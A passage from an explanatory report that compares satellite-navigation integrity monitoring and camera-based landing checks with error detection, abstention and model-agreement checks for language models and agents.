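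The results were better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, where six clinicians rated chatbot conversations and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But their most common disagreement, 63 cases out of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Raters this far apart will disagree on whether an error crosses the limit, though raters who differ by one category in the middle of a scale may still agree. The conformal guarantee would then cover errors that the chosen raters call harmful, which may not be the errors that harm patients.

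For numerical outputs, an alert limit carries over almost unchanged. For text, a severity scale is a reasonable substitute where experts can list the serious errors and largely agree on them. Where they can't, a statistical guarantee on severity would be more precise than the labels it relies on.

### What follows a warning

When a crew gets a warning on an approach, they fly a missed approach, a published procedure for climbing away from the runway, and can then try again or go elsewhere. This uses extra time and fuel, but the aircraft normally stays safe.

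When an AI system abstains, it may hand over to a doctor, run a search, take another measurement or leave the user with nothing. The harm from abstaining therefore depends on what happens next, which Yu and Liu's formula for net value makes explicit. Suppose a system answers 20% of questions, its answers are worth 1 point each on average, and each abstention subtracts 0.1 points because an expert is available. The net value is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 points per question. If nobody is available and each abstention subtracts 0.5 points, the net value is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 points per question, so the same threshold does more harm than good.

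Medical advice can cause harm by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools on 1,100 consultation tasks. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from what a model leaves out separately from harm caused by what it says, and found harm from omission in all six models it tested. An omission is worse than an open abstention because the user doesn't know anything is missing, but these results still rule out treating every withheld answer as safe.

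The reason a system abstains can help determine the fallback. Boursinos and Koutsoukos distinguish sets with several answers from empty ones because they may call for different actions. If a set contains two drugs, another blood test might be enough to choose between them. If the set is empty, the case should probably go to a person. *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a positioning system take extra measurements or switch to another method where its confidence is consistently low.

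Each new attempt to answer uses up some of the permitted risk. If a model abstains, runs a search and then answers, that answer can still be wrong without a warning. If each attempt has a 2% limit on unflagged errors, the total risk over five attempts could reach 10%. Designers would have to divide the total permitted risk among the attempts, as receiver designers divide it among possible exclusions.

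### Time to alert for agents

A model that only answers questions can check its answer before showing it, so the warning need not come late. Timing matters more for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails, moving money or deleting files.

The 6-second time to alert on an LPV-200 approach is useful because the crew can still climb away. An agent may have no such interval after it acts. If it sends a confidential file to the wrong person, a warning one second later can limit the damage but not undo it. The deadline for warning an agent is just before the first action that nobody can reverse, which could be an hour after the mistake. If an agent misreads an account number at step 3 and pays the money at step 9, a warning at step 8 is still in time.

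*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on detecting corrupted satellite signals, counts a threat as undetected unless the alarm comes within the time to alert. By that standard, a monitor that reviews an agent's log at the end of the day misses every irreversible error, however accurate it is, though it may still help prevent the next one.

The detectors in that paper add up evidence over several measurements, which can reveal errors too small to stand out in any one of them. An agent about to take an irreversible action may not have time to gather such evidence. Designers can create time by holding an email for a minute or a payment for a day, or by moving files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them. A slower but better monitor can then give a useful warning, if the warning reaches someone who can stop the action.

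Stopping can do damage too. If a warning makes an agent halt while moving records between databases, after it has deleted the originals but before it has saved the copies, the records are lost. Agents therefore need a counterpart to the missed approach at every step, such as keeping the originals until the copies are safe. If a step has no safe way to stop, the check has to come before the task begins.

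## How has navigation integrity monitoring been applied to neural networks?

The most direct application of RAIM to neural networks is in camera-based systems that help aircraft land. The corners of a runway have surveyed positions, much as satellites have known orbits, so a computer can check whether a network's estimates of where the corners appear in a photograph are consistent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind, developed at Stanford and Airbus.

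### From a photograph to a pose

The system has to find the aircraft's pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three angles. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop of the photograph and, instead of a pose, produces a coarse grid of scores for each of the runway's four corners. The software turns each grid into probabilities and estimates the corner's position as the average of the cell positions, weighted by those probabilities. This estimate can fall between pixels, so it can be finer than the grid.

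The network also outputs a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate. Images don't come labelled with the right uncertainty, so training uses a loss that depends on both the error and the reported standard deviation. A large error adds less to the loss if the standard deviation is also large, but a large standard deviation itself adds to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the standard deviations match the network's typical errors.

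A solver then searches for the pose from which the surveyed corners would appear closest to the network's estimates, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. The four corners supply eight measurements and the pose has six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom are left for checking. The test statistic is

q = Σ [ (uₖ − ûₖ)² / σ²ᵤ,ₖ + (vₖ − v̂ₖ)² / σ²ᵥ,ₖ ]

where uₖ and vₖ are the network's coordinates for corner k, ûₖ and v̂ₖ are the coordinates at which that corner would appear from the solver's pose, and the σ terms are the reported standard deviations. This is the residual test from RAIM with pixels in place of ranges. A large q means that no pose fits all four corners well.

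| | Satellite receiver | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | One range per satellite | Two pixel coordinates per corner |
| Unknowns | Three coordinates and the clock error | Three coordinates and three angles |
| Known in advance | Satellite orbits | Surveyed corner positions |
| Fewest needed for a solution | Four satellites | Three corners |
| Fewest needed to detect a fault | Five satellites | Four corners |
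| Source of the error sizes | Ground monitoring and standard models | The network, separately for each image |

The check works because the runway's shape is known from a survey, independently of the network. Valentin and colleagues point out that a network can be very confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so its own standard deviations are not enough. The survey's accuracy does not depend on the image. The check also requires the network to estimate the runway's corners instead of the pose. A network that estimated the pose directly would give six numbers for six unknowns, leaving no extra measurements to check for consistency.

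The test can still miss errors that affect all the corners together. With a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide, shifting all four corners 10 pixels to the right looks almost exactly like turning the camera 0.08° to the left. The solver would output the turned orientation, and q would stay near zero. Valentin and colleagues note that the test weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and can miss a fault altogether if the correlation is perfect. One network estimates all four corners from one image, so there is less reason to expect independent errors than with satellites that carry separate clocks.

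### What the tests found

The experiments used LARD, a public collection of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks supplied the image features. The same networks had mean errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels with a conventional output layer instead of the averaging step. All models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The team split the images at random, so the validation set may include runways that also appear in the training set. The team calls for further tests on real-world images.

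On the validation images, q closely followed the chi-squared distribution that the theory predicts. To test fault detection, the team used a mistake they describe as common, in which the network places the far end of the runway too close, by 184 metres in their example. They simulated this error for every validation image by moving the reference points 184 metres and leaving the network's estimates unchanged. The resulting values of q were clearly separate from the normal ones.

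These synthetic faults, all of one type and size, show that the geometry can expose a large error of this kind, but not how often the network makes such errors or how well the test would catch a 30-metre one. The team also cropped each image so that it always contained the runway. A real system would first need a detector to find the runway, and that detector could also fail.

The printed algorithm doesn't match the text, which says the system raises an alert when q exceeds a threshold. The algorithm calculates the chi-squared probability density at q and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is ½e^(−q/2), which is highest when the corners agree perfectly. With a threshold of 0.1, this rule would reject an image with q = 1, where the density is 0.30, and accept one with q = 100. This is probably a misprint, since replacing the density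 with the cumulative probability would make the algorithm agree with the text.

### When the reported uncertainty is wrong

The paper also contradicts itself about inaccurate standard deviations. It first warns that understating them causes too many alerts and that overstating them makes the test less sensitive. It then recommends overstating them slightly, saying this keeps the test sensitive but causes more false alarms.

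The test divides each discrepancy by its standard deviation, so its results depend on how accurate those standard deviations are. For a false-alert rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold on the test statistic q is 23.0. If every standard deviation is 20% too large, q shrinks by a factor of 1.44. False alerts then fall to about 1 in 16 million, but a fault has to be 20% larger in pixels to produce the same q. If the true errors are 20% larger than reported, false alerts rise to about 1 in 3,000. The network underestimated its errors by roughly this much on the validation images, and the authors suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

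Overstatement is still safer than understatement if the system also calculates a protection level, because the protection level then grows by the same 20% as the faults that escape the test. Understatement shrinks the protection level while the real errors stay the same size.

### A bound that allows for missed faults

The 2025 system could reject an image but could not bound the pose error when a fault went undetected. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, by Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, adds a bound for each of the six pose coordinates. A fault here means any corner error that departs from the network's Gaussian model, such as one caused by a misidentified runway edge.

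The calculation starts from a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, half for noise and half for faults. The authors assume that each corner is faulty once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. About 4 images in 10,000 then contain a fault, so the test may miss a fault with probability

5 × 10⁻⁶ / 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.25%.

The alert threshold comes from a permitted false-alert rate, also 1 in 100,000. With that threshold, the test misses 1.25% of faults that shift the residuals by about 7 standard deviations, a shift denoted λ.

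To convert λ into metres or degrees, the algorithm looks for the most damaging kind of fault. For each corner, it finds the direction of pixel error that moves the pose furthest for a given amount of visible disagreement. The ratio of pose error to disagreement is the slope g. The protection level for pose coordinate j is then

PLⱼ = λ · gⱼ + K · σⱼ

where gⱼ is the largest slope for any corner, σⱼ is the standard deviation that noise alone gives to coordinate j, and K is about 4.6 for this risk.

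The bound covers faults of any size. If a fault is larger than λ, the test misses it less than 1.25% of the time, which keeps such faults within their share of the risk. Smaller faults move the pose by less than λ · gⱼ, so the error can exceed the protection level only if the noise is also unusually large.

The weakest input is the fault rate. Satellite fault rates have been monitored for years, but the paper says no comparable record exists for networks that locate corners. It leaves measuring the rate to future work, and says that anyone using the bounds in operation would first have to establish a limit on the fault rate.

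The method also makes the strong assumption that corners fail independently. With four corners, it can protect against only one faulty corner at a time, because two good corners supply just four measurements for six unknowns. If failures are independent, two or more corners are wrong in about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible here. But placing the far end of the runway too close, as in the 2025 tests, puts two corners wrong at once. If the network did that more than once in 100,000 images, this error alone could use up the entire risk budget. The residual test detected the 184-metre version of the error, but it would miss some other two-corner errors because they fit a wrong pose exactly.

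### A simulated approach

A simulation calculated protection levels for a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, adding 1 pixel of Gaussian noise to each coordinate. It used no photographs or neural network.

Distance along the runway was the hardest coordinate to bound. From 2 kilometres away, its protection level was over 700 metres, while the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 metres. At that distance, the runway is about 184 pixels wide in the image, so a 1-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by about 11 metres. Moving along the approach path also changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the camera up or down.

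The protection levels fell sharply when other instruments supplied the aircraft's angles and the camera had to estimate only the aircraft's position. At 2 kilometres, they were under 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. The vertical level is well within the 35-metre alert limit for an LPV-200 approach, but the level along the runway exceeds the 40-metre horizontal limit. On a 3° descent, a 140-metre error along the runway would put the aircraft about 7 metres too high or too low.

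Knowing the camera's angles also helps to expose errors that all the corners share. If every corner shifts sideways by 10 pixels, the solver can no longer fit the shift by turning the camera. At a distance of 1 kilometre, the shift would imply a sideways error of 1.4 metres at the near end of the runway and 5.4 metres at the far end, and no single position fits both.

Adding reference points also lowers the protection level. At 1 kilometre, with the angles unknown, the protection level along the runway fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20 and under 26 metres with 30. The noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of points, and the fault term shrinks faster, as n^(−3/4). With five or more points, the method can also protect against two faulty points at once, though this raises the protection level.

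The protection levels are all proportional to the pixel noise, which the simulation assumes is 1 pixel. The 2025 network typically output a standard deviation of about 1 pixel, but apparently in pixels of the cropped image. From 1 kilometre away, the simulated runway would be about 800 pixels tall, and the 2025 procedure would shrink it at least fourfold to fit the crop. One pixel in the crop would then equal at least 4 in the original image, so with the same network, the protection levels at that distance could be four times as large as in the simulation.

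The risk budget is also fifty times looser than the one for an LPV-200 approach. Matching that budget would raise the protection levels by only about a fifth, if the assumed fault rate is right. False alerts would be harder to reduce. At 30 images a second, a 150-second approach involves 4,500 tests. If the tests were independent, a false-alert rate of 1 in 100,000 per image would interrupt more than 4% of approaches, while the continuity requirement allows only 8 in 100,000. Errors that persist from one image to the next would reduce the number of interruptions, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

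Finally, the derivation treats the relationship between pose and pixels as linear near the estimated pose. This is questionable for a 700-metre bound at a distance of 2 kilometres. Moving 700 metres closer would make the runway appear 283 pixels wide, but the linear approximation gives 248.

### Conformal bounds on the same problem

Conformal prediction can bound the error in an estimated pose without assuming Gaussian errors or a fault rate. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) does this for household objects on a table. The method draws a circle or ellipse around each point that a network detects on the object. The calibration score for an image is that of its worst point, so with 90% probability the shapes contain all the true points. The poses that place every point inside its shape form a set that contains the true pose with the same probability.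 The method then calculates an upper limit on how far the true pose could be from the average of poses sampled from this set.

With 200 calibration images, coverage on 1,214 test images was generally within 5 percentage points of the target. The test images included the calibration images, which pulls the measured coverage towards the target. When the circles were large, some limits on the rotation error reached 180°, the largest error possible, so they were uninformative. Each limit took about 8 seconds to calculate, longer than the 6-second time to alert on an LPV-200 approach.

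The set of possible poses can be empty. Since the object's shape is known, an empty set means that at least one circle doesn't contain its point, much as a failed RAIM test means that the ranges conflict. When Yang and Pavone's sampling finds no valid pose, their software still returns an answer by averaging poses that it hasn't checked against the circles, rather than raising an alarm. A landing system could abstain in that case.

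Beyer Bruvik and colleagues argue that these conformal sets are not protection levels, because they don't model specific faults, divide a risk budget among them or connect the bound to an alert limit. An operator could easily meet the last objection by comparing the bound with an alert limit. The other two matter more, because a conformal set accounts for faults only at the rate they occur in the calibration images, and 200 images cannot support a finite bound with a miss rate below about 1 in 200.

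Exchangeability would be harder to defend on a landing approach. Yang and Pavone justify it by noting that the photographers took at most one image from each of many evenly spaced viewpoints. A landing approach produces video, and they warn that exchangeability typically fails for video.

Other researchers have applied conformal prediction directly to runways. *Conformal Prediction for Regression Models with Asymmetrically Distributed Errors* (Vilfroy, Bombrun and colleagues, 2024) bounds errors in locating the runway from an aircraft. It keeps the sign of each error, so the interval can extend further on one side than the other. This was particularly useful for runways with very long approach ramps, where the angular errors were lopsided. An extension uses information about how the image was taken to maintain coverage for each kind of condition, which is closer to what aviation requires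 than average coverage across all conditions. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier step of finding the runway in the image, which Valentin and colleagues took for granted. A landing system would still have to translate either method's bounds on runway location into a bound on the aircraft's position.

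### Learned bounds in cities and buildings

That translation usually involves adding errors from several sources, which is awkward with conformal intervals. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding two 90% intervals doesn't generally give a 90% interval for the sum. Dividing the permitted risk among the sources is safe, even if the errors are dependent, but the result can be very wide. For the average of ten errors and a risk of 1 in 1,000, it gives a bound of 3.7 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 from combining Gaussian overbounds on independent errors.

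Liu and colleagues train a network to produce a Gaussian overbound adjusted to current conditions. One data set comes from a car driving between tall buildings, where reflected signals cause large range errors. The network's inputs are each satellite's elevation, direction and signal strength. They report tighter bounds than standard methods across their tests. On a simulated distribution with three peaks, the bounds for a risk of 1 in 1,000 were 28.6 units apart, compared with 30.8 for a standard method and 23.8 for the true distribution.

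However, the guarantee doesn't reach far into the tails. By default, training enforces the bound at 100 evenly spaced points of the distribution. The outermost is at about the 1% level, far from a risk of one in ten million. Extending the guarantee between those points requires further assumptions. Liu and colleagues also left conformal methods out of their comparisons because of the problem with sums, so their results don't show how the two approaches would compare on a single error.

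In *Positioning Integrity via Uncertainty Quantification*, Bartoletti, Palamà and colleagues locate phones indoors from differences in the arrival times of 5G signals, using either least squares or a machine learning model. They estimate the uncertainty of each position and use it to decide when to raise an alert. For least squares, one measure of uncertainty comes from the residuals, as in RAIM. They report promising detection results in a simulated open-plan office. Their definition of integrity risk matches aviation's, except that they average it over all the phones in the network.

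For vehicles in road tunnels, *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling an error bound only a candidate protection level until tests have established its coverage and integrity risk. By that standard, the error bounds for camera-based landing are also only candidate protection levels.

### What European regulators ask for

European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular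 areas of aviation.

EASA's approach to monitoring a network in operation is broader than a consistency test. *CoDANN II*, an earlier EASA study with the company Daedalean, discusses runtime monitoring together with detecting inputs unlike the training data. EASA's guidelines also use an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a network is meant to work. The corner test checks the network's outputs, so it could accept an image from outside that domain if the estimated corners happened to fit a runway. A landing system would therefore need a separate check on its inputs.

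*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a network. For camera landing, that evidence would have to include a measured rate of corner faults and tests of whether the corners tend to fail together.

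## Can a language model check its answers as a receiver checks its satellites?

The landing system can check a network's corner estimates because it knows the runway's shape. A language model asked for a date of birth gives one answer, and there is no geometry to check it against. To get the redundancy that a fifth satellite provides, a designer has to collect more answers or outside evidence and compare them. The table lists the main options.

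| Source of redundancy | What the system compares | How everything could agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Several answers from one model to the same question | The model has learned something false |
| Reworded questions | Answers to different phrasings, or to a claim and its opposite | The same, unless the error depends on the wording |
| Several models | Answers from different models | The models learned the same mistake from similar data |
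| Retrieved documents | The answer and a text from a search or library | The document is wrong, or the model misreads it |
| Outside checks | The answer and a program's output, a proof checker's verdict or a measurement | The check tests the wrong thing |

### Semantic entropy

A language model picks each word partly at random, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Differences in wording mean little, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured how much the answers differ in meaning. Their method has three steps:

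1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main tests).
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get its share p(c), and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

If the model's probabilities are not available, the fraction of samples in each group works about as well. Suppose we ask a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. If seven answers correctly name KRAS G12C and three name KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The system abstains when the entropy is above a threshold.

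Like the residual test in RAIM, this check measures disagreement without needing the truth for comparison. But the noise in range measurements from healthy satellites is known in advance, so a receiver can calculate its threshold from the permitted rate of false alerts. Nobody knows beforehand how much a model's correct answers vary, so its threshold has to be set using labelled questions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Their main statistic was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy based on exact wording and a classifier trained on examples of the model's right and wrong answers.

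Some false alarms came from the grouping step. A model asked when a television service had launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need extra steps because a model may mention different facts each time it writes one. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

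The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not help when a model has learned something false and repeats it consistently. All the samples then fall into one group, and the entropy is zero.

### Wrong answers that repeat

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later found that such errors are common. In some data sets, nearly half of the questions on which every sample agreed had a wrong answer. The paper's alternative to semantic entropy uses the model's raw scores for each word, because converting them to probabilities discards information about how strongly the model favours any word at all. Semantic entropy cannot rank answers to questions on which every sample agreed, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. The raw scores reached between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but still a weak signal.

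Other successors require less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from a model's internal state instead of from many samples. A probe that imitated semantic entropy perfectly would also miss every error that semantic entropy misses.

Training a model to follow instructions may make its confident errors more common and harder to detect. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. When the researchers sampled those questions again ten times, 68% of the confident errors recurred. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but 0.51, close to chance, on the tuned ones.

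The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with other results. Farquhar and colleagues also used tuned models, and Ma and colleagues measured 0.70 for one of the models in Huang's study, on a question set that Huang's group also used. Huang's group sampled answers less randomly than Farquhar's did, which makes repeated answers more alike and may explain part of the gap. The finding that models repeat their errors is more solid than the exact AUROC.

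*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so abstaining on the other 23% would have lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. Newer models get many more of these questions right, so the error rates are dated. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step, and the same rule would have cut its error rate from 42% to 28%.

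The students wrote their own prompts, so the data also show how rewording affects the answers. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it, though on average only two or three students tried each question and some may have shared code. Shuffling the multiple-choice options was more revealing than rewording, because it showed that part of the agreement came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions.

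A more demanding form of rewording uses logic as a receiver uses geometry. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without any labels, the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It could not catch models that accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

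### Faults across a whole constellation

Receivers can also miss an error that all their measurements share. If all five measurements in the earlier example are off by 10 metres, every subset agrees, the test detects nothing and the bound is wrong. *Advanced RAIM* uses the term wide fault for a fault that affects several satellites of a constellation at once. In the worst case, the faulty ranges exactly match those a receiver would measure somewhere else, so no comparison within the constellation can reveal the fault.

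Russia's constellation, GLONASS, has had two wide faults. In one, successive adjustments to the clock reference left some satellites on one reference and the rest on another. Ranges from the two groups would disagree, but a receiver designed to handle only one bad satellite could not reliably tell which group to use. Another likely cause of wide faults is an error in the Earth orientation parameters, which relate the satellites' orbits to the rotating Earth. All the satellites use the same parameters, so an error rotates all the broadcast orbits together. The computed position rotates with them, but the ranges still agree.

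ARAIM handles this with a second constellation, which lets solution separation leave out a whole constellation at a time, but the protection level becomes much larger.

A receiver that uses only one constellation can't check for a fault across the whole constellation by leaving it out, because no satellites would remain. Under the rules in *Advanced RAIM*, it must instead subtract the probability of such a fault from its risk budget, as it does with rare combinations of faults. The ARAIM subgroup's example puts that probability at 1 in 10,000 per approach, 500 times the whole budget for an LPV-200 approach. A single constellation could therefore support such approaches only if its operator could justify a far lower figure. With two constellations, both would be wrong on one approach in 100 million if their faults were independent. Aviation treats faults that span constellations as too unlikely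 to count, and separate ground control is a good reason to expect them to be rare.

### How often models share errors

Different companies build language models, as different operators run satellite constellations, but the companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Pullen and colleagues warn about this kind of common vulnerability in satellites and receivers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Across 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted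 for company and other shared features.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to remove that effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Their version also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. On both of their benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

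To see what such correlations do to a check, suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and the system releases an answer only if they agree. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both models are wrong on 1% of questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an average ρ of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge. At that correlation, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.46 × 0.09, or 5.1%, of questions. The table assumes that each question has four options. It also assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time if their errors are independent, and 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues measured,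 if their errors are correlated.

| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 851 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 3 | 31 |
| Models disagree, so the system abstains | 187 | 118 |
| Error rate among released answers | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The two correlations come from different models and questions, so the result is only a rough guide. Requiring agreement still cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.5%, but someone who assumed independence would expect about 0.4%. Correlated models also disagree less often than independent ones, so the system abstains less and looks more useful.

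### Does diversity restore independence?

Some designs rely heavily on redundancy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes an architecture that runs each step several times and chooses the result by vote, and claims that this redundancy guarantees reliable outputs. One reply to the evidence on shared errors is that designers could make the guarantee hold by choosing more varied models.

Using different models works better than asking one model repeatedly. In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. With 10% error rates, two answers would both be wrong on 8.2% of questions if they came from the same model, and on 4.8% if they came from different models.

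Choosing models from different families adds much less. In Chen's 15-model test, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them, which corresponds to 5.8% and 5.1% in the two-model example. Two models from the same family with error rates of 8% would do better, at 4.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

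Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges is worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, and Kohli chose to include sentences on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

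Chen explains the limit with a model that closely resembles ARAIM's treatment of wide faults. Some questions defeat every model, with probability π. On the rest, each model fails independently with probability a. All m models then fail on a share of questions equal to

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves π unchanged. To match the two-model example, π would have to be about 4.9% and a about 5.4%. A third model would lower the share of questions that every model gets wrong from 5.1% to only 4.9%. If all errors were independent, the third model would lower that share from 1% to 0.1%.

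Real models are less uniform than that, but they still fail on some of the same questions. All 15 models in the mixed test were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Some of these shared failures may come from faulty answer keys, which would produce the same pattern.

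The format of the question also mattered. Chen found no multiple-choice science questions from GPQA that all the models got wrong, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all of them failed on 10. With four options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess correctly. Failing together on an open question is less dangerous if the models give different wrong answers, because the system can then detect the disagreement and abstain. The results do not show how often this would happen, because Chen counted failures without checking whether the wrong answers matched.

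### Checks with their own access to the truth

The landing system relies on its runway survey, and a check on a language model similarly needs information that did not come from the model or from the text that misled it. Asking the model to verify its own answer adds no such information, and asking a second model adds less than it seems to. In the two-model example, the second model repeats 31% of the first one's wrong answers.

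Running code is different, because a program's behaviour does not depend on any model's judgement of it. Chen gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems and ran their programs against each problem's tests. All 18 models failed the same 5 problems. Choosing among their programs could not have produced a correct answer to those problems, but running the tests showed that every program was wrong, so a system could have abstained.

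This independence disappears if the same model writes both the program and the tests. Suppose a user asks for the number of days from Monday to Friday, meaning to include both. A model that leaves out the first day will write a program that returns 4 and a test that expects 4. Running the test confirms only that the program does what the model intended. Similarly, a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

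Retrieved documents can provide a partly independent check on a model's answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes systems that compose answers from pre-approved sources and can refuse when those sources contain no evidence. How independent the check is depends on the source. A birth register has its own record of a person's date of birth, but a web page may have copied the date from an article that was also in the model's training data, so its agreement with the model would be little evidence that the date is right. Search can also lead two models that would have disagreed to make the same error, if both read the same mistaken page. And a model can misinterpret a correct document, so retrieving one does not guarantee a correct answer.

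Designers therefore need to know how often a check misses the errors that a particular model makes, which may be far more often than it misses errors on average. A set of tests might catch 99% of randomly inserted bugs but few of the bugs caused by a model's misunderstandings. Measuring this miss rate requires labelled examples of the model's own mistakes.

For many questions, a system has no outside check, like a receiver with only one constellation. ARAIM's accounting rule would then count the whole probability of a shared error toward the permitted risk. In the two-model example, shared errors occur on 3.1% of all questions, so agreement between the models could not support a limit of 1%, however many times the system asked them.

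## How well do language models decline when they should?

A designer with no outside check can still measure how often a model is wrong on labelled questions, then make it abstain often enough to meet a target error rate. Some methods do this with a statistical guarantee. Most models in everyday use have no such guarantee and abstain only as often as their training led them to.

### Withholding the whole answer

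Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to a Gemini Pro model from 2023. The model answers a question once by choosing the most likely words, then ten more times with some randomness. The confidence score is the number of random answers that the model itself judges to match the first. If the score is below a threshold, the system abstains. The threshold is calibrated so that, on average, the system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on at most a fraction α of all questions.

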